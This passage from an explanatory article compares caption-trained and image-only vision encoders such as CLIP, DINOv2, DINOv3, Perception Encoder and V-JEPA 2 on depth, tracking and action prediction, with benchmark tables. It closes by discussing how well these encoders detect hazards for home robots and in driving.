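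The choice of training images could make up for missing captions. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images with charts, tables or documents, its score on text and charts rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, above CLIP's 36.1%. Training on many images of near-accidents might similarly improve an encoder's representation of hazards. But the team used a vision-language model to find the images with text, and a model that misses hazards would be bad at finding images of them.

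The choice of images also seems to explain much of DINOv2's advantage in estimating depth. With a linear probe, the typical error indoors was 0.34 metres for DINOv2, 0.49 for Web-DINO and 0.52 for MetaCLIP, a caption-trained encoder trained on web data similar to Web-DINO's. Removing captions while keeping web images therefore brought only a small improvement. DINOv2's training images resembled the benchmarks more closely, and it also trained at a higher resolution.

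A 2026 preprint, *Pretraining Objective Shapes Cross-Category Generalization in Affective Image Prediction*, compared CLIP with a vision transformer of the same family trained on ImageNet's category labels. It used the photographs from Conwell and colleagues' study of valence and arousal. CLIP's frozen features predicted the ratings better, especially for image categories left out of the probe's training. The preprint attributes the difference to the training objective, but the encoders were also trained on different images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

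### What recent encoders learn besides captions

Many recent encoders combine caption matching with other tasks. SigLIP 2's task of locating captioned regions teaches it where named things are, and its hidden-patch task rewards knowledge of layout that captions don't describe. For example, an encoder can better predict a covered patch at the edge of a stove if it represents where the visible part of a pan handle leads. *TIPSv2* (2026) combines similar tasks with two kinds of captions. But none of these tasks rewards the encoder for treating the handle as more important than a towel.

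*DINOv3* (2025), which introduces DINOv2's successor, compares the last-layer patch vectors of several frozen encoders. Perception Encoder, in the table, is a caption-trained encoder from Meta. V-JEPA 2, also from Meta, learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of videos. Depth errors are in metres, and lower is better. The other figures are scores out of 100.

| Encoder | Depth error, indoors | Depth error, roads | Matching points on one object | Tracking objects | Recognising motion |
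|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.494 | 3.27 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.590 | 4.12 | 39.9 | 49.8 | 69.0 |
| Web-DINO | 0.466 | 3.16 | 55.0 | 69.5 | 67.3 |
| DINOv2 | 0.372 | 2.62 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 67.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.309 | 2.35 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 70.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | – | – | – | – | 73.8 |

Image-only training improves some kinds of spatial information but not all. The image-only encoders do better on depth, matching and tracking, which are relevant to judging how close a child is to a stove. But SigLIP 2 recognises motion better than DINOv2, and V-JEPA 2 recognises it better than every encoder trained mainly on still images. SigLIP 2 also beats Web-DINO by ten points at matching corresponding parts of different objects of the same kind.

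### Depth in the middle layers

Perception Encoder has the worst depth scores in the table only because the test used a linear probe on its last layer. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested every layer with a more flexible prediction network and also measured tracking. The table compares each encoder's best layer with its last.

| Encoder | Depth error, best layer | Last layer | Tracking score, best layer | Last layer |
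|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| SigLIP 2, 400 million parameters | 0.306 | 0.329 | 51.4 | 45.3 |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 0.279 | 0.290 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.249 | 0.309 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Perception Encoder, spatially aligned | 0.262 | 0.275 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

The best layer of Perception Encoder beats the best layer of DINOv2 at estimating depth. This supports the expectation that caption-trained encoders hold details in their earlier layers and discard them before the output. Up to layer 32 of Perception Encoder's 50, each patch vector draws mainly on nearby patches. From layer 33, a few background patches start to collect information about the whole image. Bolya and colleagues describe the remaining layers as a decoder that builds the summary vector for caption matching.

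Further training made the detail available at the output. The last layer learned to reproduce the encoder's own layer 41 and to follow the segmentation model SAM 2.1 in grouping patches that belong to the same object. This would make the outline and position of a pan handle easier for a later stage to use, but it added no information about danger.

The training recipe also affected how much spatial detail the encoder kept. Bolya and colleagues used the same 2.3 billion captioned images but changed the recipe, for example by gradually increasing the image resolution. The best layer's score for detecting objects was almost ten points higher than with ordinary CLIP training. The recipe included a small extra task with hidden patches, so it was not purely caption matching. It also included mirrored images, which may make the summary vector less likely to record left and right.

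### Predicting the next action

Video training comes closest to supervising intent, because a model can learn by predicting what happens next. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this on recordings of people working in kitchens. A probe used the encoder's output for a clip ending one second before an action to predict the action's verb and object, such as "lift" and "pot". The probe did better with larger versions of the encoder.

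This test measures the share of actions that appear among the model's top five guesses, averaged over types of action. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report 40.8% in *V-JEPA 2.1*. They apply the encoder's training task to visible as well as hidden patches and to several layers at once. With a linear probe, the encoder's indoor depth error was 0.307 metres, about the same as DINOv3's, so it does well on both motion and geometry.

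Adding language to a model's training doesn't necessarily weaken anticipation. *VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a video model that also learns from text. After fine-tuning, it scored 34.2% on the kitchen test, 1.5 points more than V-JEPA 2 scored with an encoder of the same size. The difference is small, and fine-tuning may account for it.

The cook wears the camera in these videos, so they don't show the cook's face or posture, and the model predicts the cook's actions mostly from their hands and the objects around them. A home robot would have to predict a person's actions from across the room, which the test doesn't measure.

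### Training on fuller captions

Fuller captions could train an encoder on spatial relations directly. TIPSv2 gives each image two summary vectors. One is trained on web captions, which mostly describe objects, and the other on machine-written captions intended to describe spatial relationships. This avoids forcing one vector to match two very different descriptions. A developer could add a third vector for captions about hazards, but someone would have to produce those captions.

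Bolya and colleagues had people correct and extend 265,000 machine-written video captions, then trained the captioning model on the results. Its accuracy on one test rose from 51.9% to 71.1%. A language model then condensed each video's captions, title and description into one short caption. Training on 22 million videos captioned this way improved the encoder's average score for matching videos with text by 11 points. But even if a longer caption mentioned a cable across the floor, the language model could easily drop it from the short one. Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely mention such things unless the instructions require them.

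*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) combines long captions with pairs of images before and after an edit. Like matched pairs, the edited pairs teach CLIP about a particular difference, which a caption might not mention. The method improved results on Tong and colleagues' patterns, including a gain of 13.3 points on viewpoint, or two more correct pairs out of 15. The same approach could teach an encoder about pan handles if someone made the edited images.

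### Combining two encoders

If caption-trained and image-only encoders have different weaknesses, a system could use both. Tong and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with patch vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 blended in different proportions. The table gives the model's scores for each blend on the CLIP-blind pairs and on a general test of following instructions about images.

| Share of DINOv2 | CLIP-blind pairs | Following instructions |
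|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Even the best blend scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Alternating the two encoders' patch vectors instead of adding them raised the score on the pairs to 16.7% without harming instruction-following. This doubled the number of vectors, but giving the model even more vectors from CLIP alone barely helped. In the stronger LLaVA-1.5, the same change raised the score only from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs out of 150. The test also favours DINOv2, because its pairs were chosen from those that DINOv2 can separate.

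This gain may not require a second encoder. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) compared LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities with and without the image and favoured the words that the image made more likely. This did about as well as adding DINOv2, so LLaVA-1.5 had been underusing the information CLIP already provided.

*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) found that fusing DINOv2 directly with CLIP or SigLIP can make a model worse at locating objects, though a more stable way of training the combination gave the best results in that group. Another option is to train one encoder to imitate several, so that a robot needs to run only one. AM-RADIOv2.5, whose teachers include CLIP and DINOv2, had an indoor depth error of 0.340 metres in the DINOv3 comparison, slightly lower than DINOv2's.

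### Geometry without words for danger

An image-only encoder cannot compare a photograph with the sentence "a child is about to be burned", because it has no text encoder. Developers can add one afterwards, as in dino.txt, which *Clipstral* (2026) describes as aligning a text encoder with DINOv2 or DINOv3. The combined model is competitive with others at naming objects and strong at outlining them, but trails SigLIP at matching whole images with captions. The added text encoder still learns from captions, so it inherits their omissions.

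Image-only models learn some structure that resembles language. Fan and colleagues found that Web-DINO's embeddings became more similar in structure to those of language models as it was trained on more images. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that such models learn semantic relations between words. Neither finding shows that these models can tell which of two kitchens is dangerous.

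Someone therefore still has to supply labelled examples of hazards or train a language model to interpret the geometry. Without labels, an image-only encoder can represent the pan handle accurately and still give no warning. The extra work is a drawback, but caption-trained encoders don't avoid it entirely. Danger scores based on captions proved unreliable in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, and DINOv2 was only a few points behind SigLIP when Oneata and colleagues trained probes for object properties. For situational danger, a developer with labelled examples may reasonably prefer the encoder with the clearer geometry.

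### The missing comparison on hazards

Driving research has come closest to testing these encoders on hazards. *BADAS* (2025) fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 on 40,000 dashcam clips to predict collisions. *Beyond the Beep* (2026), which presents the next version, reports that this system outperformed earlier accident detectors and forward-collision warnings. It attributes the improvement to video pretraining, which it says captures motion that precedes a crash. That explanation is plausible, but the systems also differed in training data and design. The first version was fragile in rare situations, which its developers attribute to gaps in the 40,000 clips.

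*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared frozen encoders more directly, on detecting unusual conditions such as fog. On one set of foggy street scenes, with the same detection method, CLIP's ResNet versions had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.81, while a DINOv2 vision transformer had 0.59. Fog is a hazard for drivers, so in this case the caption-trained encoders were better at detecting one. However, the encoders differed in design and training images, and the task was to detect unfamiliar conditions, not to judge danger.

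A fairer test would freeze Fan and colleagues' CLIP and Web-DINO encoders and train the same small network on each to predict collisions. The Nexar dataset could supply the clips. According to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), half of its 1,500 videos contain a collision or near-collision. The paper uses clips that end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, when the danger may already be obvious. To find out which encoder detects a hazard earlier, researchers would also need labels marking when the hazard first becomes recognisable. The paper notes that existing datasets such as DAD, which places the accident in the last ten frames of each clip, do not mark that moment.
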